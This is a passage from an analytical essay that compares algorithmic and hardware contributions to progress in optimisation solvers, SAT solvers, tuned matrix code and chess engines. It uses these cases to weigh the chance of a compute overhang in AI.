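The model is a linear program. Linear programming finds the best plan when the goal and all the limits are weighted sums of the quantities in the plan. Suppose a workshop earns $500 on each table and $400 on each bench. A table takes six hours of carpentry and one hour of painting, a bench takes four hours of carpentry and two of painting, and the workshop has 24 hours of carpentry and 6 of painting each week. If x is the number of tables and y the number of benches, the best plan makes 500x + 400y as large as possible while keeping 6x + 4y ≤ 24 and x + 2y ≤ 6. That plan is three tables and one and a half benches a week, which earns $2,100.

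With two quantities, the limits enclose a flat shape with straight sides, and at least one of its corners is a best plan. George Dantzig's simplex method of 1947 starts at one corner and keeps moving to a better neighbouring corner until no neighbour is better. The method works the same way with thousands of quantities, although nobody can draw the resulting shape.

*Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2015) describes a test that is almost certainly the source of Grötschel's example. Robert Bixby co-founded the companies that created CPLEX and Gurobi, two leading commercial solvers (programs for optimisation problems). He ran three versions of CPLEX on the same 2 GHz Pentium 4 processor, using a planning model with 1,584,000 variables and 401,640 constraints. The 1988 version took 29.8 days, the 1997 version 1.5 hours and the 2003 version 59.1 seconds.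 Because the processor stayed the same, the 43,500-fold speedup came entirely from the software.

The 82 years is an extrapolation, probably the 29.8 days multiplied by 1,000 to account for the slower processors of 1988. Computers of that time could not have held the model in memory. A test machine of 1999 with 512 megabytes of memory could handle at most about 1.7 million quantities, according to *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022), and ordinary computers of 1988 had only a few megabytes. As with the fine grids for the Poisson equation, the old algorithm gets its worst result on a problem too large for the computers of its time.

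The model also shows an unusually large gain from algorithms. *Designing a Digital Future* introduces it as "just one example". *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012) reports that, on a broader set of linear programs, software became about 3,300 times faster between 1988 and 2004, while machines became 1,600 times faster. The planning model's gain from software was therefore 13 times the average. Such figures also tend to get larger when they are repeated. Gurobi's *Mathematical Optimization Past Present and Future (Part 2)* credits linear programming algorithms with a five-million-fold speedup, which is roughly the product of Bixby's software and hardware factors.

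Even the average of 3,300 is large, and much of it came from better versions of known methods. Bixby notes that the algorithm used on the planning model was still Dantzig's original simplex method. Its speed roughly doubled each year before and after 1997. Programmers achieved some such gains by finding ways to skip zeros, which make up nearly all the numbers in a large model because most quantities appear in only a few limits. Gains from improving known methods count against Yudkowsky's opinion that switching algorithms often matters much more.

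Other linear programs fit his opinion better. By 2012 the original simplex method was rarely the fastest choice. Usually the dual simplex method, which starts from a plan that breaks some limits and repairs it, or a barrier method, which moves through the inside of the shape instead of along its edges, was faster.

Bixby recalls that in the mid-1980s, after almost 40 years of work on the simplex method, people in the field expected little further improvement. In 1984 Narendra Karmarkar published a fast method that led to the barrier algorithms, and the competition revived work on the simplex method too. After 2004 the improvement in standard linear methods almost stopped. A long plateau is therefore weak evidence that a field has reached its limit, but the rapid improvement that followed the simplex plateau still took more than a decade.

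### Whole numbers and cutting planes

The workshop can't sell half a bench. Mixed-integer programming handles this by requiring some of the quantities to be whole numbers, which also lets planners express yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to open a warehouse (1) or not (0). Rounding the answer to the linear program is unreliable because the result may be impossible or may not be the best plan. Three tables and two benches would take 26 hours of carpentry, which is too many, and three tables and one bench earn only $1,900. The best whole-number plan is four tables and no benches, which earns $2,000.

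The standard method, branch and bound, solves the linear program first and then splits the problem on a quantity that came out fractional. Here one branch allows at most one bench and the other requires at least two. The solver finds the best linear plan in each branch, drops any branch that cannot beat the best whole-number plan found so far, and splits the rest again. The workshop problem takes five linear programs. In the worst case, each extra yes-or-no decision doubles the number of branches, so a large problem can require millions of linear programs or take too long to finish.

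Solvers can avoid much of this splitting by adding a cutting plane, an extra limit that removes fractional plans without removing any whole-number plan. Ralph Gomory found a systematic way to derive such limits in the late 1950s. In the workshop, adding one eighth of the carpentry limit to one quarter of the painting limit gives x + y ≤ 4.5. The workshop makes only whole pieces of furniture, so x + y is at most 4. With this limit added, the best linear plan is four tables and no benches, so the solver does not have to split the problem.

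### Bixby's test of successive versions

In late 2007 Bixby ran the versions of CPLEX released since 1991 on identical machines, using 1,852 real mixed-integer problems from companies and universities. Each run was limited to 30,000 seconds, a little over eight hours. For each pair of successive versions, he took the problems that at least one of them solved, divided the older version's time by the newer one's, and calculated the geometric mean of the ratios. Multiplying these means gave a total speed-up of 29,530-fold in 16 years, or about 90% a year.

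Almost every version of CPLEX was faster than the one before, but two steps stand out. It became about 5.5 times faster in 1994, when the dual simplex method matured, and more than 10 times faster in 1998. Together these steps account for about 1.7 of the total 4.5 orders of magnitude of speedup, so progress was uneven but far from a single leap.

The total of 29,530 depends heavily on how Bixby combined the results. Andrea Lodi's direct comparison of the first and last of these versions, cited by Koch and colleagues, found a mean speed-up of only 67.9 on 1,734 problems. This figure is too low, because the 1991 version solved just 15% of the full set within the time limit, compared with 67% for the 2007 version, and a problem that would have taken ten years still counted as 30,000 seconds. Multiplying the speed-ups between successive versions avoids part of this distortion, but each speed-up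 is then averaged over a different group of problems. The product is the speed-up for a hypothetical problem that gained the average amount from every release.

Bixby's later figures also show how much the choice of problems matters. In 2012 he put the gain from Gurobi 1.0 to 5.0 at 16.2-fold. For the same two versions, his 2015 slides give 12.8 and his 2017 slides, *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*, give 9.3, presumably because the test set had changed. The 2017 slides put the total mixed-integer gain since 1991 at over 1.3 million-fold, or 1.8-fold a year. That total includes the 29,530-fold gain and has the same weakness.

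AI researchers have compared these data with progress in their own field. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) points out that the head of a solver company designed and ran the analysis, and so had an incentive to find large gains. It adds that averaging over many problems makes progress look smoother than it is for any one of them, and that the solver gains were the fastest measured improvement its authors knew of in a related field over such a period. Optimisation is therefore closer to the best case for algorithmic progress than to the typical one.

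### The backlog of 1998

The jump of 1998 resembles a compute overhang in some respects. Between the mid-1970s and the late 1990s, commercial mixed-integer solvers became faster mainly because computers and linear programming improved. The search itself changed little. Meanwhile, mathematicians steadily published results on cutting planes and on ways to simplify a problem before solving it. For version 6.5, the CPLEX team set out to include as many of these ideas as possible. Bixby labels the result "Mined Theoretical Backlog" in his chart.

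The ideas had already worked on older machines. In 1983 Harlan Crowder, Ellis Johnson and Manfred Padberg modified a commercial solver to use cutting planes and solved real problems that had seemed intractable. Tony Van Roy and Laurence Wolsey did the same with another solver in 1987. For more than ten years, then, companies owned computers that could have solved much harder planning problems if their software had used the published mathematics.

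Bixby blames the success of the 1970s programs, which were good enough to dominate the market and so held back change. They were also closed systems that researchers found difficult to build new methods around. Many specialists considered Gomory's general cuts useless in practice until Egon Balas and colleagues revived them in the 1990s. Part of the delay may also have been technical. A solver has to solve the linear program again after adding a cut, and the dual simplex method, which does this efficiently, matured in CPLEX only in 1994.

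A tenfold gain is at most a small overhang, far short of what the low-compute view requires. But gains were much larger on hard problems. Koch and colleagues cite a comparison of CPLEX versions from 1997 and 2002 on 758 problems. The mean gain was 12-fold overall, but 528-fold on problems that had taken the older version more than 27 hours. Selecting problems the old solver was slow on exaggerates the gain, since some were slow only because that solver made unlucky choices. Even so, a user with the right hard problem could have seen a gain of several hundredfold within five years, most of it probably from one release.

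To solve a simplified version of one supply-chain scheduling problem, the 1997 version of CPLEX examined 489,870 branches, while the 2007 version examined 12. The users had simplified the problem because they could not get good answers to the original. The newer version solved the original in about 100 seconds and gave a 20% better answer. The users therefore used the saving to solve the full problem, leaving little computing power idle.

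The jump also came from combining many methods rather than from a single discovery. The new solvers used about nine kinds of cutting plane, a dozen quick methods for finding good plans, and many small simplification rules. Each had a modest effect, but customers received them all at once. A similar jump in AI would require a large stock of published methods that nobody had tried together at scale. Such a stock is harder to imagine while many well-funded laboratories are searching the literature for ways to save compute, but the leading optimisation companies of the 1980s also had good reasons to search.

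### Twenty years across several companies' solvers

Thorsten Koch and his co-authors tried to measure progress without relying on one company's product. For each problem, they compared the fastest solver available around 2001 (CPLEX, Xpress or, for linear programs, MOSEK) with the fastest solver of 2020. Solvers with similar average speeds could differ by a factor of 1,000 on a single problem, so a user with access to all of them would do much better than a user with one.

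To estimate the hardware gain, Koch and colleagues ran an unchanged part of CPLEX on 16 network problems. It averaged 1,146 seconds on an 870 MHz Pentium III and 56 seconds on a recent Intel i7, a factor of about 20. The factor was half as large when other programs kept the rest of the i7 busy. To estimate the software gain, they ran old and new solvers on the i7. The yearly rates in the table follow from their totals.

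| Problem type | Hardware gain | Software gain | Software gain per year | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 20 | 9 | 12% | 180 |
| Mixed-integer | 20 | 50 | 22% | 1,000 |

These rates are much lower than Bixby's. The period begins after the 1998 jump and, for linear programs, mostly after the fast growth of the 1990s. The table also covers only problems that both generations of solvers could finish within a day, which leaves 105 of the 339 mixed-integer problems.

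Most of the progress lies in problems that the old solvers could not finish. In the 2017 edition of a standard benchmark, 149 of 240 mixed-integer problems could not be solved by any old solver within 24 hours, even on the modern computer. The new solvers took an average of 104 seconds on them. Dividing a day by 104 seconds gives a factor of 830, but Koch and colleagues reject this figure because nobody knows how long the old solvers would have taken. They show that an analyst can get almost any average speed-up by changing the time limit or the way failures are counted. On this benchmark, a time limit of one hour gives a speed-up of 37, a limit of 24 hours gives 335, and counting each failure as 100 times the 24-hour limit gives 8,125.

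More compute would not have made up for the old solvers' weaker algorithms. When Koch and colleagues raised the time limit from two hours to 24, the old solvers finished only 14 more problems. This is because the solvers search by branching. If the number of branches doubles with each additional decision, a machine twelve times faster can handle only three or four more decisions, while a cutting plane can remove whole regions of the search. In such a field it makes little sense to combine hardware and algorithms into one figure for effective compute, because one cannot replace the other.

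This fits Byrnes's view that scale alone will not produce general AI. But the 149 problems became solvable over two decades in which companies released improved solvers every year or two. The paper also reports that each new idea helped a smaller share of problems than earlier ideas had. The test conditions favoured the new solvers, because developers had tuned them on the benchmarks used in the test. Some problems from the 2003 edition could not be solved by either generation.

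### The SAT time leap

Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, is the general form of 3-SAT, with conditions of any length. Engineers use SAT solvers to check chip designs and to find compatible versions of software packages. Suppose program A needs libraries B and C, but B and C cannot be installed together. Let a, b and c be true if the corresponding package is installed. The conditions are then "a is false or b is true", "a is false or c is true", and "b is false or c is false". If a is true, the first two conditions force b and c to be true, which breaks the third, so the user can install B or C but not A.

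Until the 1990s, the leading exact solvers worked mainly by backtracking. They set one variable, followed the consequences, and returned to the last choice when a condition failed. In a large problem, such a solver can run into the same conflict thousands of times in different parts of the search. From 1996 onwards, new solvers identified the choices that had caused a conflict and added a condition forbidding that combination everywhere in the search. This method, called conflict-driven clause learning, together with better data structures and better rules for choosing the next variable, led to what researchers in the field call a revolution.

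*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) compared solver progress over the following two decades with hardware progress. The old solvers were Grasp (1996), zChaff (2001) and siege (2003), and the new ones were Glucose (2016), CaDiCaL (2019) and MapleSat19 (2019). The old computer, from 1999, had a 467 MHz Pentium III, and the new one, from 2019, had 3 GHz Intel Xeon processors. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 problems. The table gives the number of problems solved.

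| Solvers | Old computer | New computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old, average of three | 53 | 80 |
| Old, solved by at least one | 87 | 124 |
| New, average of three | 94 | 191 |
| New, solved by at least one | 124 | 198 |

New solvers on the old computer did slightly better on average than old solvers on the new computer, and the two groups tied at 124 problems when each could use its best solver for every problem. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms contributed at least as much as hardware. Individual solvers benefited unevenly from twenty years of hardware progress. Grasp solved only three more problems, while siege went from 37 to 93. MapleSat19, the winner of the main solver contest in 2019, solved 195 problems on the new computer but only 77 on the old one, fewer than either of the other two new solvers. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it closely to modern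 machines.

The experiment counts solved problems instead of measuring speed-ups, but it allows a rough estimate of the algorithmic gain. If new software on the old machine matches old software on the new machine, the gain at this time limit is about as large as the difference in speed between the machines. The clock rate had risen more than sixfold, and modern processors also do more in each cycle. Koch and colleagues measured a factor of 20 between similar generations of processor, so the algorithmic gain for SAT was probably a factor of a few tens over twenty years. The problems were deliberately chosen so that they were not entirely beyond the old solvers, and the gain on harder problems may have been much larger.

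The comparison also depends on its starting point, because all three old solvers already used clause learning. Fichte and colleagues left out several backtracking solvers that solved fewer than 20 of the problems even on the new computer. They did test a set of solvers by Donald Knuth, who had written one for each period in the same style, so differences in programming skill play little part. His plain backtracking solver solved six problems on the old computer and four on the new one. His clause-learning solver solved 31 on the old computer and 98 on the new one, so on these problems the change of method helped more than twenty years of better hardware.

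Of the results in these experiments, Knuth's come closest to the change of algorithm that Yudkowsky and Byrnes have in mind, but two details make the contrast less sharp. When a separate program simplified the problems first, backtracking on the new computer solved 45, more than clause learning solved on the old one. The revolution also took at least five years, from Grasp to zChaff, as researchers added one component after another. Annual SAT competitions tracked much of the later improvement, so anyone following the field could see it happen.

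### Rewriting the code, and new chips

Re-running old programs measures everything that changed in the software, including how well it uses the machine. Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *There's plenty of room at the Top*, argue that such gains will have to replace part of the progress that once came from smaller transistors. Their best-known example multiplies two matrices, each 4,096 numbers wide, by the ordinary method. Slides for a programming course by FastCode (2024) list the steps from a simple Python program, which took 21,042 seconds (almost six hours), to a final version that took 0.39 seconds on the same machine, 53,292 times faster.

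| Change | Running time afterwards (seconds) | Gain from this change |
|---|---|---|
| Python to Java | 2,387 | 8.8 |
| Java to C | 1,156 | 2.1 |
| Reordering the loops | 178 | 6.5 |
| Compiler settings | 54.6 | 3.3 |
| Using all processor cores | 3.04 | 18 |
| Dividing the matrices into blocks | 1.30 | 2.3 |
| Vector instructions, in two steps | 0.39 | 3.3 |

The factor is even larger than the planning model's, but none of it comes from an algorithm that needs fewer operations. Every version carries out the same 137 billion multiplications and additions. The Python program used less than a thousandth of a percent of the machine's arithmetic capacity, because it spent its time interpreting instructions and left most of the hardware idle. Reordering the loops helps because the processor then reads numbers that are adjacent in memory.

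The final version reaches 42% of the machine's theoretical peak, so further rewriting could speed it up by a factor of 2.4 at most. It runs at about the same speed as Intel's library, which any programmer could have used from the start. AI developers already train their models with such highly tuned libraries, so they cannot expect to gain a factor of thousands from the same source. But if the first working version of a new learning algorithm were a slow prototype, rewriting it could quickly make it need far less compute, creating an overhang. More generally, *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* expects gains from software, algorithms and new hardware designs to be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic", with diminishing returns.

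Recent linear solvers combine a change of algorithm with a change of hardware. Koch and colleagues knew of no leading solver in 2020 that used GPUs. The simplex and barrier methods run poorly on GPUs because they mostly do irregular calculations on tables that are largely empty, and many of these calculations must wait for earlier results. In 2021 researchers at Google introduced PDLP, a linear solver that adapts a method from image processing. It improves a plan through many small corrections, each needing little more than multiplying the table of limits by a list of numbers. A GPU can do thousands of the individual multiplications at once. The method usually takes many more steps than other methods and is slow to reach high precision, but on very large problems the parallel work can make up for that.

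Nvidia made its GPU solver, cuOpt, open source in 2025, and *An overview of mathematical programming solvers*, a 2026 survey, lists GPU acceleration among the field's latest advances. Tests on old machines would show little improvement from these solvers, because much of their advantage depends on GPUs. They are also a modest example of an algorithm arriving after the hardware it needed. Companies had bought large numbers of GPUs for graphics and AI before anyone had a good way to solve linear programs on them, so once the method existed, its users could start with chips that were already installed.

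## Old and new chess programs on old and new computers

A chess program always has a move ready and usually finds a better one with more compute, whereas a SAT solver that runs out of time has no answer. AI systems also improve gradually with compute, so chess may be a closer comparison for them than logic or planning. Enthusiasts have kept many old chess programs working and can play them against new ones on any machine and at any speed.

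### Ratings and searched positions

Chess players measure strength by Elo rating, in which only the difference between two ratings is meaningful. According to Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, a player rated x points above an opponent should score 1/(1 + 10^(−x/400)) points per game on average, where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. A 200-point lead gives an expected score of 76%, and a 400-point lead gives 91%. Grandmasters are usually rated 2500 or more, and the world champion Garry Kasparov peaked at 2851.

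A chess program chooses a move by looking ahead. It tries its own moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies, and so on. It scores the final position of each sequence, using factors such as the remaining pieces and the safety of the kings, and plays the move that leads to the best score if both sides choose well. The number of positions it examines per move is a convenient measure of compute, but a rough one for comparing different programs, because some do more arithmetic on each position.

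A typical position has 30 to 40 legal moves, so looking ten moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, would mean examining about 3 × 10¹⁵ positions. Alpha-beta search lets programs skip most of them without changing the result. Suppose the first move a program considers keeps the game level, and the second allows a reply that wins a knight. The program can drop the second move without looking at the opponent's other replies. At best, this method reduces the effective number of moves at each step to about 6. Later programs also search unpromising moves less deeply, and they stop searching a line if one side would be winning even after passing its turn. These shortcuts occasionally miss something, but Regan credits them with much of the progress in software because they bring the effective number below 2.

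A chess program that considers 6 moves at each step has to examine about 60 million positions to look ten moves ahead. A program that considers only 2 has to examine about a thousand, a reduction by a factor of about 60,000. For a search only three moves deep, the same improvement reduces the number of positions by a factor of 27. Better search therefore helps more when the search is deeper. Since faster computers can search deeper, the advantage of a new program over an old one should depend on the speed of the machine they run on.

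### Christiano's two tests

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano divided progress in chess engines into better software, bigger computers, and software that is better adapted to bigger computers. He wanted to isolate the effect of better software because it indicates what a large increase in research on algorithms could achieve, and he offered up to $10,000 for a convincing experiment.

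His first test measures how little compute the new program needs to beat the old program running on hardware of its own time. The second measures how much compute the old program needs to match the new program running on modern hardware. In his invented example, the new program wins with 1% of the old hardware's compute, a 100-fold gain, while the old program would need 10,000 times the new hardware's compute.

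The two tests should give different answers because programmers choose methods that suit their machines. If a feature slows a program down and helps only in deep searches, the programmers of 1995 were right to leave it out. On a modern computer that omission is a handicap, which inflates the second test's estimate of software progress. The first test has a smaller bias in the other direction, because few people still try to write the best possible program for a slow machine and they may have missed some gains.

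The first test is more relevant to the low-compute view because it measures how much compute is saved at a fixed level of ability. The second shows whether more compute could have replaced the new algorithm.

### Stockfish on the computers of the 1990s

The LessWrong user hippke had carried out much of the first test in *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020). Stockfish 8, a 2016 version of a free program that has been among the strongest for most of the past decade, played 10,000 games against slower versions of itself and against older programs. The number of positions it could examine was limited, and hippke used old benchmarks to work out which processors could have examined that many.

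Stockfish 8, a chess program from 2016, had a rating of about 3400 at the speed of a 2019 computer. At 68 million instructions per second, its rating fell to 2850, the same as Kasparov's. A 100 MHz Intel 486, a home computer chip from 1994, could run 70 million instructions per second, so an ordinary PC with this software could have played at Kasparov's level three years before IBM's Deep Blue beat him in 1997. Deep Blue was a supercomputer with 30 processors and 480 special chess chips. The gap between old and new software was two to three orders of magnitude at its widest, or slightly more than ten years of hardware progress. The gap was smaller on the slower machines of the 386 era, and hippke expects that future algorithms will not widen it beyond three orders of magnitude on a 486.

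In a follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), hippke published the ratings behind the curve. Starting from 17.5 million positions per move, hippke halved Stockfish 8's thinking time twelve times and measured the rating loss at each step. The table groups the steps in fours, so each row represents a sixteenfold cut in compute.

| Positions per move | Change in rating | Points lost |
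|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million to 1.1 million | 3302 to 3205 | 97 |
| 1.1 million to 68,000 | 3205 to 2802 | 403 |
| 68,000 to 4,300 | 2802 to 1903 | 899 |

Gaining 100 rating points therefore takes 16 times as much compute at the top of the table and less than 1.4 times as much at the bottom. The individual steps are noisy because hippke played only about 100 games for each of the early ones. The curve also differs between programs. Houdini 3, a leading program of 2013, gained at least 70 points per doubling up to about 4 million positions per move, while Stockfish 8 fell below 70 at around 1 million.

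Part of the flattening comes from chess itself. In *Stockfish plays practically perfect chess from 120 + 1.2*, Jouni played two recent versions of Stockfish against each other. They drew 98% of their games with one minute each and all of them with two minutes. If 98% of games are draws, the better side can score at most 51%, a lead of about seven rating points. When draws are this common, even a large saving in compute hardly changes the rating, so rating points are a poor measure of algorithmic gain.

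The follow-up also revised the date at which Stockfish 8 would have reached Kasparov's level from 1994 to 1997. Programs of the time reached that level on home computers in about 2006, so hippke still describes the gap as about ten years. But the new date is hard to reconcile with the table, which implies that a rating of 2850 takes about 83,000 positions per move. At the 22.5 seconds per move that hippke used to calibrate the ratings, this is 3,700 positions per second. Stockfish 8 searched 1,000 per second on a 386 from 1989 and 6,200 on a Pentium from 1995, which again suggests a date around 1994. On a processor from about 2006 it searched 777,000 per second, 210 times the speed it needed. The measurements therefore fit a gap of a little over two orders of magnitude better than a gap of three.

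The gap to Deep Blue is much wider. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, about 54,000 times as many as Stockfish 8 would need to match it. A gain of this size would be large enough for the low-compute view, but it took 19 years. Home computers in 2006 matched Deep Blue while examining roughly 250 times fewer positions per second, and the remaining factor of about 200 came over the following decade. Deep Blue's chips also did a different kind of work from an ordinary processor, so comparing positions per second is only a rough guide.

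These figures have several weaknesses. Limiting the number of positions on a modern computer imitates an old machine's speed but not its small memory. For the real 1990s machines, hippke relied on speed measurements published by others, and Stockfish needs changes before it runs on them. The comparison with Kasparov is also indirect, because his rating came from games against people and Stockfish's from games against programs. But this does not affect the size of the gap much. If Stockfish's rating were 200 points too high or too low, the compute needed to reach Kasparov's level would change by a factor of three or four.

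### Old programs with modern amounts of compute

For the second test, *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (hippke, 2021) compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much compute to match the newer version, while a good desktop processor had become about eight times as fast. In a reverse match, which gave Stockfish 13 less compute instead, it played about evenly while searching 375,000 positions per move against 10 million for Stockfish 3, a factor of 27. The two factors are close, which suggests that adaptation to bigger computers contributed little to the improvement over those eight years. However, the reverse match lasted only ten games, and all the games allowed each side 30 seconds or less.

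A factor of 32 in eight years is a gain of 54% a year. Stockfish's developers test new versions against old ones, which exaggerates the improvement in rating points. The two versions are 631 points apart in those tests but only 379 apart on a public list that includes many other programs. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods for measuring research progress, converts Stockfish's ratings into compute at about 99 points per doubling. At that rate, 379 points would be a factor of 14 and 631 points a factor of 82. The factor of 32 that hippke measured directly falls between them.

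Christiano had hoped for a test with a much older program and suggested Fritz, the 1995 computer world champion, but versions from before 2001 do not work with today's testing software. Instead, hippke used Rebel 6.0, a leading program of 1994. In a first run on a modern computer, Rebel lost all 1,000 games, so the result could not show how much weaker it was. In a longer run of 1,911 games on rented Amazon machines, Rebel drew 18 and won none. From this, hippke calculated that Rebel was 941 points weaker, with an uncertainty of 63, and had a rating of about 2690 on the new hardware. Its rating on a 90 MHz Pentium had been 2415, so about 200 times as much compute had added only about 270 points.

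The two programs were evenly matched when Rebel examined 16 million positions per move and Stockfish 13 only 20,000, a factor of 800. That factor does not answer either of Christiano's questions. It probably overstates the gain on 1994 hardware, because Rebel's author did not design it to search 16 million positions. It also understates how much more compute Rebel would need to match Stockfish at full strength. Some amount would be enough in principle, since any program that could search every line to the end of the game would play perfectly, but nobody knows how much.

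Other tests of this kind gave old programs even larger advantages. Zhukov (2020), in *Stockfish 11 at 120k nodes per move*, matched Stockfish against Fruit 2.1, a strong program of 2005, on the same processor core. Fruit had 140 minutes per game and Stockfish had eight seconds, plus extra time per move in the same ratio of 1,000 to 1. This is like running Stockfish at about 1,300 positions a second in a game of normal length, close to the speed of a 386. Stockfish still won easily, according to a participant in the forum thread *The future of computer chess* (2025). This version of Stockfish did not yet use a neural network. The algorithmic gain was therefore more than a factor of 1,000 in 15 years, or at least 58% a year, although part of the measured gain comes from Fruit's poor use of so much time.

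Another participant objected that much of this progress depended on large memories and fast machines, which let programmers use methods they could not have used before. Someone replied that Stockfish needs at most 512 megabytes for such fast games, and that their own computer already had two gigabytes in 2005. That is a good answer for Fruit's time but not for the 1980s, when some chess computers had eight kilobytes of working memory.

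A match on more ordinary equipment had a similar result. Silver (*Komodo 8*, 2014) had heard two strong players, one of them a grandmaster, say that chess programs had improved over the previous ten years only because computers had become faster. He ran the new program Komodo 8 on a smartphone against Deep Shredder 10, from 2006, on a desktop computer about 50 times as fast. Komodo won four games and drew two. Six games are too few to measure the gain precisely, but they are enough to refute the two players' claim.

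### How much of the progress was software

Rating lists provide an independent check on these experiments. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found that the best chess programs had gained about 50 points a year for four decades, and that hardware could account for roughly half of this. Grace estimated how many points faster machines should have added and credited software with the rest. The hardware estimate is uncertain. One older estimate credits hardware with 200 points for every additional move of search depth, which would leave no software progress between 1978 and 1989. Grace finds that implausible, since the program Rybka later gained about 200 points between two versions on equal hardware.

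Grace describes the progress as smooth from year to year until a jump in 2008, when Rybka 3 appeared. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds no jump as large as ten years of ordinary progress. It estimates the 2008 jump at four years of progress and attributes part of it to new hardware in the rating contest. At 50 points a year, four years of progress is 200 points, which is equivalent to about four times as much compute at 99 points per doubling. By the same conversion, a sudden gain equivalent to a thousand times as much compute would have added almost 1,000 points.

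Estimates of software's share of the improvement in computer chess vary widely, even when they come from direct comparisons. In *Progress in 30 years by four intervals of 7-8 years*, Laskos played leading programs from successive periods against each other on one modern processor core in 2017, and compared the results with estimates of how much playing strength faster processors had added.

| Period | Hardware gain (points) | Software gain (points) |
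|---|---|---|
| 1987–1994 | 150 | 100 |
| 1994–2002 | 300 | 250 |
| 2002–2009 | 100 | 420 |
| 2009–2017 | 70 | 480 |

Software accounts for two thirds of the total of 1,870 points, but most of the software gain came after 2002. Laskos credits a few programs in particular, including Fruit and Rybka. Fruit's author had published its source code, so other programmers could study its methods. Laskos estimates that the programs improved by only 1,230 points on the human scale, so the total, which comes from games between programs, overstates the progress by about half. The hardware column leaves out additional processor cores, which became common in the last two periods.

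Robert Hyatt got nearly the opposite split from his own program, Crafty. According to *Are improvements in computer chess due mostly to hardware or software?* (VandeWettering, 2014), the 2010 version was 360 points stronger than the 1995 version on the same machine. Computers had become about a thousand times as fast, which should have added 800 points at 80 points per doubling. Hyatt thought both numbers were too high but trusted their ratio, which attributes about a third of the total gain to software. Laskos used the leading program of each period, and Crafty may have improved more slowly than the field as a whole.

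*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) implies an even larger share for hardware. It compares the strength of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 with the compute they used. A tenfold increase in compute was associated with 242 more points, and differences in compute explained 88% of the variation in strength. Compute grew by 38% a year, so this relation would assign it about 34 of the 37.6 points that programs gained each year. But the correlation also includes the effect of any software improvements that coincided with the growth in compute. Running old and new programs on the same machine separates the effect of software from that of hardware.

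The share of the rating gain due to compute also depends on the period. In his Stockfish and Rebel comparisons, hippke attributes about half of the gain over ten years to compute, but only about 22% over 25 years, because each additional doubling of compute adds fewer points. This makes the percentage a poor measure of a compute overhang. The reduction in compute needed for a fixed playing strength is more useful. In most of these tests, it was between one and three orders of magnitude over eight to 27 years.

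### Neural networks and stored computation

Programmers used to hand-code the rules for judging a position. In 2020 Stockfish adopted NNUE, a small neural network that judges positions and runs quickly on an ordinary processor. *Estimating Idea Production* shows a clear jump in Stockfish's efficiency that year. Part of the 32-fold gain from Stockfish 3 to Stockfish 13 therefore comes from a trained network, and the comparison leaves out the compute used to train it.

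Leela Chess Zero uses a much larger network that learned by playing against itself. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, hippke estimated that it would reach a rating of about 3000 on a 200 MHz Pentium, and that Stockfish 8 would need half the compute to do so. Leela gains slightly more than Stockfish from additional compute and loses more when compute is scarce. Some networks would not fit in an old machine's memory. If general AI also depended on GPUs with large memories, the world's many older computers would add little to an overhang.

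The board game Go is a more extreme example. A commenter on Christiano's proposal points out that the Go program KataGo ranks as a strong amateur, at about 2300 on the Go server's own scale, even when it runs on a single processor core with only one playout per move, which means almost no search. The commenter adds that programs from before neural networks cannot reach this rank even on large clusters. This is a larger algorithmic gain than any in chess, judged only by the compute it takes to play.

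The commenter credits the network mainly to new hardware, which made training large networks practical, rather than to a better algorithm, because the main ideas are old. If training takes T operations and each move then takes r, playing N moves takes T + Nr operations. Suppose T is 10²¹ and the network reduces the compute per move from 10¹³ operations to 10¹⁰. It then saves compute overall only after about a hundred million moves. A popular program can easily play that many, but a single team on a 1990s computer could never have finished the training.

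For this reason, Christiano wanted to leave out learned knowledge, or at least measure its effect, if producing it took more compute than the old program's developers had available. Including it could greatly overstate what human research on algorithms achieves. That rule is right for his purpose, but learned knowledge matters for AI because training is the main way to produce ability. The Go result therefore supports the low-compute view for running a system, but not for training one.

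Storing the results of earlier computation does not always help much. Endgame tables list the result of perfect play for every position with a few pieces left, and the tables for up to seven pieces take up 140 terabytes. According to *Useful data*, a page of Stockfish measurements, the six-piece tables added about 15 points to Stockfish 8 and fewer than three to Stockfish 15. Tables help only with the positions they contain, but a trained network can also evaluate new ones. A learning method that makes past computation useful in this way is an algorithmic advance in its own right, although the total computation it uses includes training.

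Programs with hand-written rules also depend on computation that the comparisons leave out. Stockfish's developers test each change in thousands of fast games on volunteers' computers. In *The future of computer chess*, Ed Schröder, who wrote the program Rebel, describes such testing as a separate source of progress. He credits the idea to Christophe Theron, whose two slow Pentium computers could play two test runs of 800 games a day, enough to keep his program on top for about two years. Laskos thinks programmers could have written the software for such tests in the 1980s but did not do so until about 2005.

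One participant in the thread *Computer chess progress over say the last 20 years?* argues that this testing also makes new programs better suited to old machines. In a very fast game on a modern computer, a program examines about as many positions per move as it would have in a normal game twenty years earlier. If so, Christiano's first test is fairer to new programs than it appears, because their developers have in effect been tuning them for slow hardware. But the developers needed fast hardware to play so many test games. A 1994 PC could have run a program at Kasparov's level but could not have done the testing that produced Stockfish 8. Similarly, researchers might need a large cluster to discover a general AI that could then run on a single GPU.

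## Competitions and long-run records: how smooth was progress?

Few fields have kept their old programs working, as chess has, but many more have published results year by year, as contest times, ratings or tables of records. These results often reflect improvements in both algorithms and hardware. They still help show whether progress was steady or came in jumps, because they cover decades and many different problems.

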